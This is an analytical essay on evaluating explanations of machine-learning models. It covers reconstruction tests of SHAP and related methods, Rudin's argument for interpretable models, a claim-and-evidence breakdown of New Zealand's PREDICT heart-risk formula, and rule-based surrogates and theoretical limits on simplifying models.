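Selbæk and Hammer estimate that leaving out the coefficients lowers the score by only 1% to 2% at correlations typical of real data. That matches their results on synthetic data with a correlation of 0.3. But on their real datasets, refitting raised the average partial dependence score by 15%, from 0.702 to 0.805, so the estimate seems too low.

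### Scores on real and synthetic data

The study used 13 real datasets on subjects such as wine quality, spam and the strength of concrete, with 270 to 8,192 cases each. It also used nine synthetic designs that varied the correlations and the strength of the interactions separately. For each dataset and design, Selbæk and Hammer trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on 20 random splits of the data. The table gives the average R² against the models' predictions on the real datasets.

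| Method | Score | With shuffled curves | With refitted coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Shuffling keeps all the heights on a curve but assigns them to the wrong input values. After shuffling, all four scores fell below zero, meaning the rebuilt predictions were worse than always predicting the model's average. The test therefore depends on the shapes of the curves. LIME's score fell least because its fitting procedure shrinks its slopes, which makes its curves fairly flat, and adding up flat curves gives something close to the average even when the curves are wrong.

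SHAP's lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant, but the difference between ALE and partial dependence was not. The second result is surprising because ALE was designed for correlated inputs, and real inputs are usually correlated. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that interactions may cancel out ALE's advantage, but they haven't tested this.

SHAP's lead over partial dependence shrinks from 0.096 to 0.018 after refitting, so most of its advantage seems to come from curves of about the right height rather than better shapes. That advantage still matters to someone who reads the curves as drawn, without refitting them.

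The averaging step might also have helped SHAP, since partial dependence doesn't use it. To check, Selbæk and Hammer applied the same averaging directly to the model's predictions, without using any explanation. After refitting, the resulting curves scored 0.781, below SHAP, ALE and partial dependence but above LIME's 0.762. Averaging alone therefore doesn't account for SHAP's result, but even SHAP's refitted curves scored only 0.042 higher than these.

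On all five synthetic designs with independent inputs, SHAP scored below partial dependence, by an average of 0.005. The difference is tiny, but the theorem implies it, because SHAP can only add noise to curves that are already optimal. SHAP scored higher on 12 of the 13 real datasets. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the ranking depends entirely on correlation. This is plausible, but the real datasets differ from the synthetic ones in many other ways, so a comparison at several known correlations would be better evidence.

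They also excluded one real dataset because the partial dependence curves for its support vector machine did so badly that their results dominated the averages. Including it would have widened SHAP's lead over partial dependence.

### Quality measures that prefer damaged explanations

Researchers have proposed many other ways to score explanations. Selbæk and Hammer tested five of them by damaging explanations on purpose and checking whether each measure still preferred the original:

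- *Faithfulness correlation*, from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, sets random groups of inputs to reference values. It then correlates the drop in the model's output with the total effect that the explanation assigns to each group.
- *Infidelity*, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, is the squared error from the MAME tests, calculated here for random changes to the inputs.
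- *Max-sensitivity*, also from Yeh and colleagues, is the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly.
- *Complexity*, from Bhatt and colleagues, is lowest when one input gets all the credit.
- *Sparseness*, from *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018), also measures how concentrated the credit is, but higher scores are better.

The table shows how often each measure rated the original better than the damaged version. The first two columns are for random noise with a standard deviation half or twice the curve's. Guessing would score 0.5.

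| Measure | Noise × 0.5 | Noise × 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Reconstruction score | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

The damaged explanation scored better on complexity and sparseness about two-thirds of the time. Suppose the correct shares of credit for three inputs are 40%, 30% and 30%. The explanation's complexity is the entropy of those shares, −Σ p ln p, or 1.09. If noise inflates the first effect until the shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, complexity falls to 0.64, so the explanation looks better though it is now wrong. A benchmark that lists complexity and sparseness beside measures of faithfulness could easily give the impression that they detect errors, which neither was designed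 to do.

Infidelity detected heavy noise but usually scored shuffled curves better than the originals. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to the measure responding mostly to the size of the effects, which noise increases and shuffling doesn't change. Another possible reason is that the study used contributions where the formula needs slopes. The formula multiplies each change in an input by the number the explanation gives for that input. For the model 2x at x = 3, the slope is 2, but the contribution relative to zero is 6. If x rises by 0.1, the output rises by 0.2, while the contribution implies a rise of 0.6. If the study did use contributions, even a perfect explanation would have scored badly. Sarpong and Commey still include infidelity among the faithfulness measures in their reporting checklist, although they also ask for a check that the explanation changes when the model or its training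 data are randomised.

Max-sensitivity did well here, probably because noise and shuffling make curves jagged. But it doesn't measure faithfulness either, and Yeh and colleagues note that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score.

The reconstruction score did about as well as faithfulness correlation, and Selbæk and Hammer don't claim that it is better. The test may also favour the reconstruction score slightly, since they damaged the curves used to calculate it. More importantly, recognising a damaged copy of an explanation is easier than ranking two different methods, and other tests have produced conflicting rankings. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023), SHAP came closest to the known correct contributions and LIME did poorly. But in a feature-removal test in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and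 Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), LIME scored 0.984 on a neural network and SHAP 0.839 when only the top three inputs were removed.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that we should expect such conflicts, because "faithful" does not specify what an explanation means or which changes should test it. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has no job or has large debts, and an applicant has both problems. "No job" is enough alone to produce the refusal, so it passes a test of sufficiency. But the model would still refuse the applicant for the debts if they had a job, so "no job" fails a test of whether the refusal depended on it. The right test depends on whether the applicant wants to know what would justify the refusal or what to change.

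### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin objects that for consequential decisions we should use a readable model in the first place, and even a good measure of explanations would not answer that objection. She argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" somewhere, because if an explanation matched the model perfectly, we could throw away the model and use the explanation. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for a tenth of the people it covers, and those people can't tell that theirs is wrong.

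A surrogate may give the wrong reasons for a model's predictions. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But criminal history and age are correlated with race, so a surrogate could rely on race even if COMPAS doesn't. Rudin prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

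Rudin also argues that readable models lose little or no accuracy on structured data, where the inputs already have clear meanings. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences predict arrests about as well. Long questionnaires also create more chances for mistakes. If each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms contain at least one. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least requiring companies to report how accurate readable models are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, adds that plausible explanations can discourage people from looking for a readable alternative.

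Selbæk and Hammer's figures allow a partial test of the claim about accuracy. The table compares predictions with the true outcomes rather than with the model's outputs.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes, averaged over four kinds | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Sum of SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| Sum of partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
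| Sum of ALE curves | 0.870 |
| Sum of LIME curves | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's position. The black boxes were more accurate than the additive model, and the SHAP curves contained almost as much information about the outcomes as the additive model did. A user could therefore keep the more accurate black box and still see nearly everything the additive model would show.

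The additive model's curves fully explain its decisions, whereas the SHAP curves reproduce about 80% of the variance in the black box's predictions and may miss the reason for a particular refusal. The black box's AUC is 0.017 higher, but for a parole decision, many people would prefer a complete explanation to that gain.

The additive model also had no interactions, while Rudin's claim is about the best readable model that someone can build. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared LightGBM, a standard boosted-tree program, with an explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that can include interactions between selected pairs of inputs. Across 24 real datasets, the EBM's average AUC was 0.9080 and LightGBM's was 0.9094. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026),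 an EBM with four interactions ranked above XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, on a collection of regression tasks.

The gap can be larger when a model has to be simpler. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a model whose curves can differ between groups of cases. That model closed only about a third of the gap between additive models and XGBoost. A model can also be hard to read even if we can plot it. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the surfaces EBMs learn for pairs of inputs are often too irregular to check against expert knowledge. Rudin seems mostly right about accuracy on tabular data, though the most accurate of the models called readable may be hard to read.

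### Replies to Rudin

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being exact. *SIDEs* (2024) points out that science uses many deliberate simplifications, so we should ask whether a simplification serves its purpose, not just whether it is false. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, add that we rely on human experts whose stated reasons often don't match how they reached their judgments. They cite a study in which teams of radiologists and AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI highlighted parts of the image than when it did not. The radiologists had become better at overruling the AI when it was wrong.

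This is a good reply to the claim that inexact explanations are worthless, but it doesn't fully answer Rudin. A radiologist can benefit from highlights that are right most of the time, but someone refused parole needs the reason for one decision, and good average performance doesn't help if that reason is wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge studies in which explanations made people rely too much on AI or teams perform worse. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) recommends validating such methods systematically instead of abandoning them, and a reconstruction test could help with this.

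In some cases there may be no readable model to switch to. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) gives images, sound and inaccessible older systems as examples. Rudin hopes to build some readability into image models without losing accuracy, but they would still be much less readable than three if-then rules. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen raise the harder question of what to do about large general-purpose models if explanations added afterwards don't work and readable models don't scale.

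### What the reconstruction score leaves out

The reconstruction test covers only the effects of single inputs, so describing an interaction doesn't improve an explanation's score. Selbæk and Hammer could add a surface for each pair of inputs, but their spam dataset has 57 inputs and therefore 1,596 pairs. Most of the surfaces would be nearly flat, and choosing which to keep would bring back the fitting they wanted to avoid.

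The score also doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the explanation. Forty wiggly curves could reproduce a model almost perfectly while three simple ones might score 0.6, but a loan officer would probably learn more from the three.

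## A heart-risk model explained part by part, including how the parts combine

Selbæk and Hammer rebuilt predictions by adding up the effects of single inputs, but models can also combine inputs in other ways. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, argue that a complete explanation must include how a model's parts combine, with evidence that they combine that way. Their main example is PREDICT, a model that New Zealand doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease. PREDICT isn't a black box, because its formula is public, so the example shows what a complete breakdown requires when nothing is hidden.

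### The formula

Pylypchuk, Wells and colleagues (2018), in *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction equations in 400 000 primary care patients*, fitted PREDICT to the records of 401,752 people aged 30 to 74. During follow-up, 15,386 of them went to hospital with cardiovascular disease or died of it. PREDICT estimates the chance of such an event within five years, using 12 facts about the patient and three interactions between them, with separate coefficients for women and men.

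The calculation starts from a reference patient, a European non-smoker with average age, blood pressure, cholesterol ratio and neighbourhood deprivation, and no other risk factors. Each difference between the real patient and this one adds something to a total, η, or subtracts something from it. The risk is then

risk = 1 − S₀^exp(η)

where S₀ is the reference patient's chance of getting through five years without an event, 98.3% for women and 97.5% for men. The quantity exp(η) is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means that events happen at twice the reference patient's rate.

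### Claims with evidence

Merry and colleagues build an explanation out of *annotations*, each pairing a claim about one part of the model with evidence for it. For age, the claim is that each additional year raises the risk by about 7–8% in relative terms. The evidence is the age coefficient, which is 0.0676 for men, and exp(0.0676) is about 1.07. When a part is too complicated for algebra, the evidence can come from an experiment, such as removing it and recording what changes.

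Separating the claim from the evidence lets a patient read the claim while a statistician checks the evidence. It also rules out some things people usually call explanations. For example, a list of SHAP values is not a claim about what the model does, so Merry and colleagues would count it only as possible evidence for such a claim.

The evidence has to show that a claim is true of the model, not of the world. At average blood pressure, PREDICT gives people on blood-pressure medication a higher hazard than otherwise similar people who take none, by 34% for men and 40% for women. Merry and colleagues attribute this to doctors prescribing the drugs to people already at higher risk. They are probably right, but they can't establish it from the coefficients they offer as evidence.

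### Two risk curves and three predictions

Merry and colleagues point out that someone could know exactly how a model treats age and how it treats blood pressure, and still not know what it predicts for a patient who is old and has high blood pressure. PREDICT's coefficients for men let us put numbers on this:

- A man of 74 who otherwise matches the reference patient has a hazard ratio of 4.48 and a risk of 10.8%.
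- A man of average age (about 52) with a systolic pressure of 180 mmHg has a hazard ratio of 2.30 and a risk of 5.7%.

For a man of 74 with a pressure of 180, the risk depends on how the two parts combine:

| Rule | Hazard ratio | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add the two increases | 1 + 3.48 + 1.30 ≈ 5.8 | 13.7% |
| Multiply the two ratios | 4.48 × 2.30 ≈ 10.3 | 23.2% |
| Multiply, then apply PREDICT's interaction | 10.3 × 0.62 ≈ 6.4 | 15.2% |

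PREDICT uses the third rule. Its interaction between age and blood pressure makes blood pressure matter less as men get older, so an extra 10 mmHg raises the hazard by 18% for a man of average age but by only 7% at 74. Someone who knew that models of this type multiply hazards but missed the interaction would overestimate this man's risk by eight percentage points.

### Structural and compositional coverage

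Merry and colleagues therefore require separate claims about how parts combine, each with its own evidence. The claims form a tree in which the bottom claims describe single parts, each higher claim describes how the parts below it combine, and the top claim covers the whole model. The explanation graph of a Compositional Relational Machine also records how features combine, but only for one prediction at a time.

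A complete explanation must meet two requirements. *Structural coverage* means that the lowest-level claims account for every part of the model. *Compositional coverage* means that every combination of parts has a claim explaining it.

To check structural coverage, we draw the model as a graph, with a dot for each input or calculation and an arrow wherever one passes a value to another. A dot is covered only if the claims account for all the arrows leaving it. Suppose an input feeds two calculations, which both feed the output, and we have explained only the route through the first calculation. The first calculation and the output are covered. The input isn't covered, because its arrow to the second calculation is unexplained, and neither is the second calculation, because its arrow to the output is unexplained. Structural coverage is 2 out of 4 dots, or 50%.

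Merry and colleagues call a model *inherently explainable* if a complete explanation of it exists, and *explained* once somebody has produced and verified one.

### From twelve claims to one risk

The explanation of PREDICT has 12 claims about single predictors, four about groups of predictors, and one about the whole model. We can work through it using a patient from Pylypchuk and colleagues' paper, a 55-year-old European woman with diabetes. She used to smoke, takes blood-pressure medication, and has a systolic pressure of 135 and a cholesterol ratio of 5.

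| Group | Contributions to η | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | age −0.086, deprivation 0.001 | −0.085 |
| Biomarkers | blood pressure 0.059, cholesterol ratio 0.156 | 0.215 |
| Behaviour and other conditions | past smoking 0.087, diabetes 0.570 | 0.658 |
| Treatment | blood-pressure medication 0.340 | 0.340 |

Each claim about a group is that its contributions add up. The claim about the whole model is that the four group totals also add up, here to 1.128, and that the formula converts this sum to a risk. Her hazard ratio is exp(1.128), or 3.09, and her risk is 1 − 0.983^3.09, or about 5.1%. The reference woman's risk is 1.7%.

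The interactions are harder to assign to a group because all three link predictors from different groups. Merry and colleagues put the interaction between age and diabetes in the claim about diabetes, and the one between age and blood pressure in the claim about blood pressure. This placement doesn't change the total, but a reader who looked only at the demographics group would conclude that each year of age raises every man's hazard by 7%. For a man with diabetes and average blood pressure, the figure is about 5%.

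### Mistakes in the explanation

Some of the claims don't match the evidence given for them. One is that former smokers have a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the hazard ratios beside it are 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men. Another is that diabetes roughly doubles the hazard at age 40 and multiplies it by about 1.4 at age 70, but the published coefficients give hazard ratios of 2.5 for women and 2.2 for men at 40, and 1.27 for women and 1.21 for men at 70.

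Merry and colleagues also make a mistake in how the parts combine. They include the interaction between medication and blood pressure in both the claim about blood pressure and the claim about medication, so adding up the groups as instructed counts it twice. This lowers the calculated risk only from 5.1% to 5.0% for the woman above, but from 5.9% to 4.5% for a man of average age who takes medication and has a blood pressure of 180. The full formula, which they also print, includes the interaction once.

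Merry and colleagues drafted the explanation with Perplexity, an AI tool, in under 20 minutes and spent about two hours refining it. They then checked it against the original papers, but their text still has a placeholder for the number of hours this took.

As written, the explanation fails Merry and colleagues' own criterion, which requires every claim to be valid. PREDICT itself still passes, because the mistakes are easy to correct. They were also easy to find, because each claim comes with evidence that anyone can recalculate. I think this is a better argument for the format than an error-free example would have been. Merry and colleagues also suggest that readers accepting the case study is evidence that the framework works, but readers could easily accept it without recalculating anything.

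The explanation also describes an older formula. According to Health New Zealand's *HISO 10071:2025 Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment Data Standard* (2025), the current equation for the general population adds body mass index to the predictors in the published one. Diabetes now multiplies the hazard of a man of average age by 1.51 instead of 1.75. Explaining the current equation would require a thirteenth claim about a single predictor and new numbers in most of the others.

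### Large regressions and sparse networks

Merry and colleagues think a model's readability depends more on its size and how its parts are connected than on its type, though people often treat all regressions as readable and all neural networks as unreadable.

Structural coverage is easy for a regression with 10,000 inputs, because each input gets a claim such as "this adds 0.3 per unit". Explaining how the inputs combine is harder. A reader who knows that all 10,000 contributions add up still learns almost nothing about why the model makes the predictions it does. Sorting the inputs into meaningful groups would help, but automatically generated inputs may not fall into such groups.

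The claim that everything adds up is valid and covers the only combination there is, so this failure isn't really one of coverage. Merry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their definition of an explanation, which must be understandable to its audience and serve a purpose. They are less strict about decision trees, where they accept the claim that exactly one path applies to each case. That claim is just as short and uninformative for a tree with 10,000 paths.

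For neural networks, they compare dense wiring, where every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, with sparse wiring, where most of those connections are missing. A small dense network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output has 336 connections, which gives 2³³⁶ (about 10¹⁰¹) possible sets of connections that might form a meaningful part. A sparse network with 100 connections has about 10³⁰ sets, which is also far too many to try, so the difference in number matters less than it seems. The stronger point is that missing connections suggest where one part ends and another begins.

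Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on small language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained the models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. One model used a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 connections to decide whether a piece of text should end with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records which kind it is, and a later component copies that information to the end of the text. The model still did the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, but its performance collapsed when they froze the circuit instead.

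Another of their circuits shows why it matters how the parts combine. It measures how deeply a list is nested by detecting opening brackets and averaging the signal over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal, which wouldn't happen if the circuit added the signals instead. The model did make mistakes on longer lists.

These circuits are still far from a complete explanation, since each covers only one task. The quotation-mark circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Structural coverage would require claims about the other 32 connections and everything else in the model.

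Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, give a rough idea of how much remains to be explained. They removed single weights, had a language model describe the passages where each removal changed the predictions, and tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions held up reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights they sampled in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparsity clearly helps, but even a successful description covers only when a weight matters, not what it does or how it combines with others.

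### Limits of the test

Merry and colleagues present their criterion as sufficient but not necessary for a model to be explainable, so a model that fails it might still be explainable in some other way. They nevertheless sketch an approval process in which regulators would reject a model that fails, or limit it to research. This might be a reasonable way to put the burden of proof on developers, but a rejection wouldn't show that the model can't be explained.

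The result also depends on the audience, because evidence counts only if it comes from a method the audience accepts. Merry, Riddle and Warren noted in an earlier paper, *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), that many patients could not follow even a short medical regression without a doctor's help. The same explanation of PREDICT could therefore pass with statisticians and fail with patients. Two regulators with different standards of evidence could also disagree about the same model.

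An outsider can't check structural coverage for a real black box, because this requires seeing the parts. For example, PREDICT could calculate the interaction between age and blood pressure as a separate term or as a blood-pressure coefficient that shrinks with age. Both versions would give every patient the same risk, but their graphs would be different. An outsider could explain every part of a surrogate instead, but that explanation would cover only the surrogate.

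Some claims about combinations are easier to test from outside. Four queries to PREDICT, for the reference man, the man of 74, the man with a pressure of 180 and the man with both, would rule out both simple addition and simple multiplication of hazards. But they couldn't rule out further parts. If someone added a rule to PREDICT that applied only to women of 61 with atrial fibrillation and a cholesterol ratio above 9, an outsider who never queried such a patient would have no reason to suspect it.

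## When an exact copy is unreadable and a readable rule is inexact

An outsider who can't see a neural network's parts has to explain it through a surrogate. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an exact translation of the network into logical rules may be no easier to understand than the network itself, while an approximate translation may get too many predictions wrong because the available terms can't express what the network does.

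An exact copy can be unreadable even when the predictor is a single artificial neuron. Suppose the neuron has 21 yes-or-no inputs and outputs "yes" when at least 11 of them are true. To copy it exactly with if-then rules, we need one rule for every possible set of 11 inputs, which is 352,716 rules with 11 conditions each. The rule "yes if the first input is true" is easy to read, but if all combinations of inputs are equally common, it matches the neuron only 59% of the time.

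Yet "at least 11 of the 21 are true" is both short and exact. Allowing counts in the explanation removes the conflict between readability and exactness, so the conflict depends on the language of the explanation as well as on the model.

### Minimising error under a limit on length

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, describe the conflict with the two quantities from LIME's formula. L(T, f, A) is the mismatch between a readable theory T and the black box f on a set of inputs A, and Ω(T) is the theory's complexity. With these we can state the problem as

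minimise L(T, f, A) subject to Ω(T) ≤ κ

where κ is the most complexity the reader will accept. A contains all the inputs that matter for the task if the explanation is global, and only a neighbourhood if it is local. LIME adds L and Ω together instead, which puts a price on complexity but sets no limit.

Fossemò and colleagues define an explanation slightly differently. A theory counts as an explanation if Ω(T) ≤ κ and its error is within a tolerance ε of the lowest error that any theory in the language can reach, however long. Sometimes no theory qualifies. For example, if a theory with 50 rules matches the black box 95% of the time and the best one with five rules matches it 75% of the time, there is no five-rule explanation at a tolerance of 5 points. A poor theory can also qualify at that tolerance. If no theory matches more than 60% of predictions, a short one that matches 58% is an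 explanation. This makes it important to report the error as well as whether a theory meets the definition.

### Which recipe would you prefer?

Fossemò and colleagues tested this on people's taste in food. They took the 100 most popular recipes from an Italian cookery website and asked each of 54 people to rank 21 of them, in three overlapping batches. Each person's rankings gave 210 pairs of recipes, labelled "prefers the first", "prefers the second" or "uncertain". About 17% of pairs were uncertain because the batches didn't determine their order.

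The black boxes were small neural networks, one for each person. They predicted the right label for 83% of new pairs on average. The explanations cover the ten people whose networks were most accurate.

The explanations come from ILASP, an ILP system that can learn preferences. Each line of an ILASP theory raises or lowers a recipe's cost, and the theory prefers the recipe with the lower cost. The lines have priorities, as in this example:

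| Priority | Effect on cost |
|---|---|
| 5 | dairy in a first course raises it |
| 4 | stewing raises it |
| 3 | difficulty lowers it |
| 2 | meat lowers it |
| 1 | vegetables lower it |

The theory compares two recipes at priority 5 and moves to the next level down only if they tie. If two first courses contain equal amounts of dairy and only one involves stewing, the theory ranks the one without stewing higher, no matter how much meat either contains. It returns "uncertain" only if the recipes tie at every level.

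Fossemò and colleagues measured complexity by the number of lines and allowed at most five. To explain a whole network, they gave ILASP the network's answers for 45, 105 or 190 random pairs, then tested the resulting theory on 105 other pairs. The table gives averages for the three kinds of input described in the next part.

| Inputs to ILASP | Fidelity (45 / 105 / 190 pairs) | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
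| Recipe features | 67% / 72% / 65% | 3.5 / 5.0 / 5.0 | 72 s / 1.7 h / 6.2 h |
| 15 selected features | 68% / 74% / 66% | 3.8 / 4.9 / 5.0 | 64 s / 16 min / 1.9 h |
| 10 components | 70% / 72% / 69% | 1.6 / 1.6 / 1.8 | 4.5 s / 13 s / 25 s |

At best, five readable lines matched the network's answers on about three-quarters of the pairs. Always choosing the first recipe would match about 41%, if the network's answers divide as people's did.

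Part of the gap may come from the vocabulary. The networks learned from 36 classes of ingredient, while ILASP used only 12 broader groups to keep the search manageable. A network can therefore treat butter and yogurt differently, but a theory of any length can only include a condition on dairy as a whole.

When Fossemò and colleagues raised the limit on theory length from one line to five, fidelity rose by roughly 11% to 13%, but precision and recall generally fell by 2% to 9% and the search time grew exponentially. Precision and recall may have fallen because each extra line breaks some ties, so longer theories give fewer "uncertain" answers. Nobody knows how well twenty-line theories would do, because ILASP would take too long to find them.

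More examples didn't reliably help either. Theories based on 190 pairs were less faithful than those based on 105. Fossemò and colleagues attribute this to chance, since the larger sample happened to look less like the pairs the networks had learned from.

ILASP can also learn directly from people's answers, which is closer to what Rudin recommends. Theories learned this way, with 15 features and five lines, were right 77.5% of the time, but each took about 43 hours to find.

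### Shorter theories with longer definitions

In the last row of the table, fewer than two lines match the network about as well as five, but the lines are still hard to read. They use *principal components* instead of features like meat or stewing. Principal components are weighted mixtures of all the features, chosen to capture as much of the variation between recipes as possible. A cook wouldn't know what a short rule like "prefers a high value on component 3" means.

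To make the rule readable, Fossemò and colleagues translate each component back into the roughly 5% of features with the largest weights. The table shows the rule's fidelity before this translation. The readable version leaves out most of the features in each component, so it could match the network less well, and they don't report its fidelity.

They also used the components only to select features, keeping the 15 with large weights in the first eight components and discarding the rest. The results are in the middle row of the table. These theories still use real features, and they were slightly more faithful than those that could use every feature.

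Another test compared the theories with participants' own ratings, from 1 to 10, of types of ingredient and preparation. Fossemò and colleagues replaced the signs and priorities of the features in each theory with ones based on these ratings, then checked whether the answers changed. With 105 training pairs, precision on this test was 48% for the recipe features, 51% for the 15 selected features and 24% for the ten components. Recall was 35%, 40% and 28% respectively.

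The components therefore matched people's stated tastes much less closely, while remaining faithful to the network. The test is rough because a rating of 10 gets priority 6 and a rating of 1 gets only priority 4, so the strongest likes always outrank the strongest dislikes. It also measures agreement with the person, and that person's network may have learned something different from their stated tastes.

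### Explaining one pair at a time

Shrinking the set of inputs A makes the problem easier. For each of 100 pairs of recipes, Fossemò and colleagues created altered pairs by adding random noise to the features, then had ILASP explain the network's answers to them. These are the results with 105 altered pairs and the 15 selected features:

| Size of noise | Fidelity | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 2.6 |
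| 0.1 | 86% | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 97% | 1.1 |
| 0.001 | 98% | 1.0 |

With less noise, the theories became shorter and more faithful. But with very little noise, the network can give the same answer to more than 90% of the altered pairs, so many different theories fit, as happened with the chemistry rules. If the network always prefers the first recipe, which has more meat and more cheese, "more meat is better" and "more cheese is better" fit equally well. The study also scored each theory only on the original pair, so the 98% fidelity doesn't measure how well the theories describe the network's behavior around that pair.

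For 5% to 10% of pairs, ILASP returned an empty theory, and Fossemò and colleagues left these theories out of the results because they weren't sure how to test them. By their definition, two recipes with equal costs count as uncertain, so an empty theory predicts "uncertain" for every pair. The empty theories appeared when the network was uncertain about 90% to 95% of the altered pairs. Most of these theories were probably correct, and including them might have raised the scores.

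### A rule set that grows when it fails

Another approach is to require the explanation to match the model on every case seen so far, and to let the explanation grow as necessary. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, borrow this idea from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who argued that a scientific theory has to agree with what we can observe but need not be true about what we can't. They keep a permanent record of a model's predictions and a readable surrogate that must agree with all of them.

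Their example is a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three age classes using seven measurements. The surrogate consists of boxes. Each box gives a range for up to three measurements and has one class, such as "old if the length is between these values and the weight between those". To trace a prediction, the software takes these steps:

1. It asks the network for the class.
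2. It runs LIME on that prediction and picks up to three measurements with the largest positive scores.
3. It looks up the boxes for that combination of measurements.
4. It finds the box that contains the abalone and checks that the class matches.

If any step fails, the software updates the surrogate. For a new combination of measurements, it creates a box around the single case. If the combination exists but no box contains the case, it stretches a nearby box of the same class if it can, and otherwise adds a new one. If the case falls in a box of the wrong class, the software breaks up that box and regroups its cases. Boxes for the same combination cannot overlap.

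Suppose the network classes abalone with weights of 5, 10, 15 and 20 as young, and one box covers them all. It then classes a new one with a weight of 23 as young, so the box stretches to 23. If it classes the next one, with a weight of 12, as old, the software needs three boxes instead of one: young from 5 to 10, old at 12, and young from 15 to 23. If the classes alternated from each abalone to the next heaviest, every abalone would need its own box, and the surrogate would be a list of all the network's predictions.

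That didn't happen in the test. After 4,177 abalone and 187 updates, the surrogate had only 20 boxes, spread over 16 combinations of measurements. Two of the boxes held one case each. The software can allow more than three measurements per box if two cases with different classes look identical, but the test never required this.

This is an impressively short description of 4,177 predictions, but much of the information comes from LIME's choice of measurements. With 20 boxes for 16 combinations, at least 12 combinations must have exactly one box. Within each of those, every abalone got the same class, so LIME's choice is enough to determine the class. LIME makes that choice *after* the network has predicted the class, so the surrogate can't predict anything without the network. Its boxes also don't explain why these measurements mattered.

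Müller and colleagues don't report fidelity on a separate set of cases. Still, 95.5% of abalone needed no update when they arrived, because a box with the right class already covered them. This is better evidence than a perfect match on old cases, though the network's answer helped choose the box.

The Compositional Relational Machine gives no explanation when its prediction differs from the black box's. Here the surrogate changes until the predictions match, so the user always gets an explanation. But if no existing box can stretch to include an unusual abalone, the explanation is a box containing only that abalone, which just repeats its measurements.

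### What the proofs rule out

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures the complexity of a model or explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same outputs, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The main theorem states that any explanation with a significantly shorter program than the model's must differ from the model on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, which is impossible because it is shorter than the shortest program that does so.

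The theorem is correct but fairly weak, because the explanation could differ from the model on only one input in a billion. It also concerns program length, not network size. If a network with a million weights only checks whether at least 11 of 21 inputs are true, a very short explanation could be perfect. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, and a short program can still be very hard for a person to follow.

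Some of Rao's stronger claims don't hold as stated. One is that a simpler explanation must also have an average error above zero, which fails if some inputs never occur. Suppose a stream model behaves strangely only when the land cover adds up to more than 100%. A simpler explanation could ignore that behaviour and still match the model on every real stream.

Rao's claim about random functions, which assign "yes" or "no" to each possible input by coin flip, is too strong. Rao claims that an explanation must get at least a quarter of the inputs wrong unless it is almost as long as the full table of answers. But for a table of 1,024 answers, an explanation could store 768 and use the more common answer for the other 256. At most 128 would be wrong, which is an eighth. For large tables, the extra instructions this needs add very little length. Rao's proof does work for explanations shorter than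 about 18% of the table, so random functions are still hard to summarise, but trained models are not random functions.

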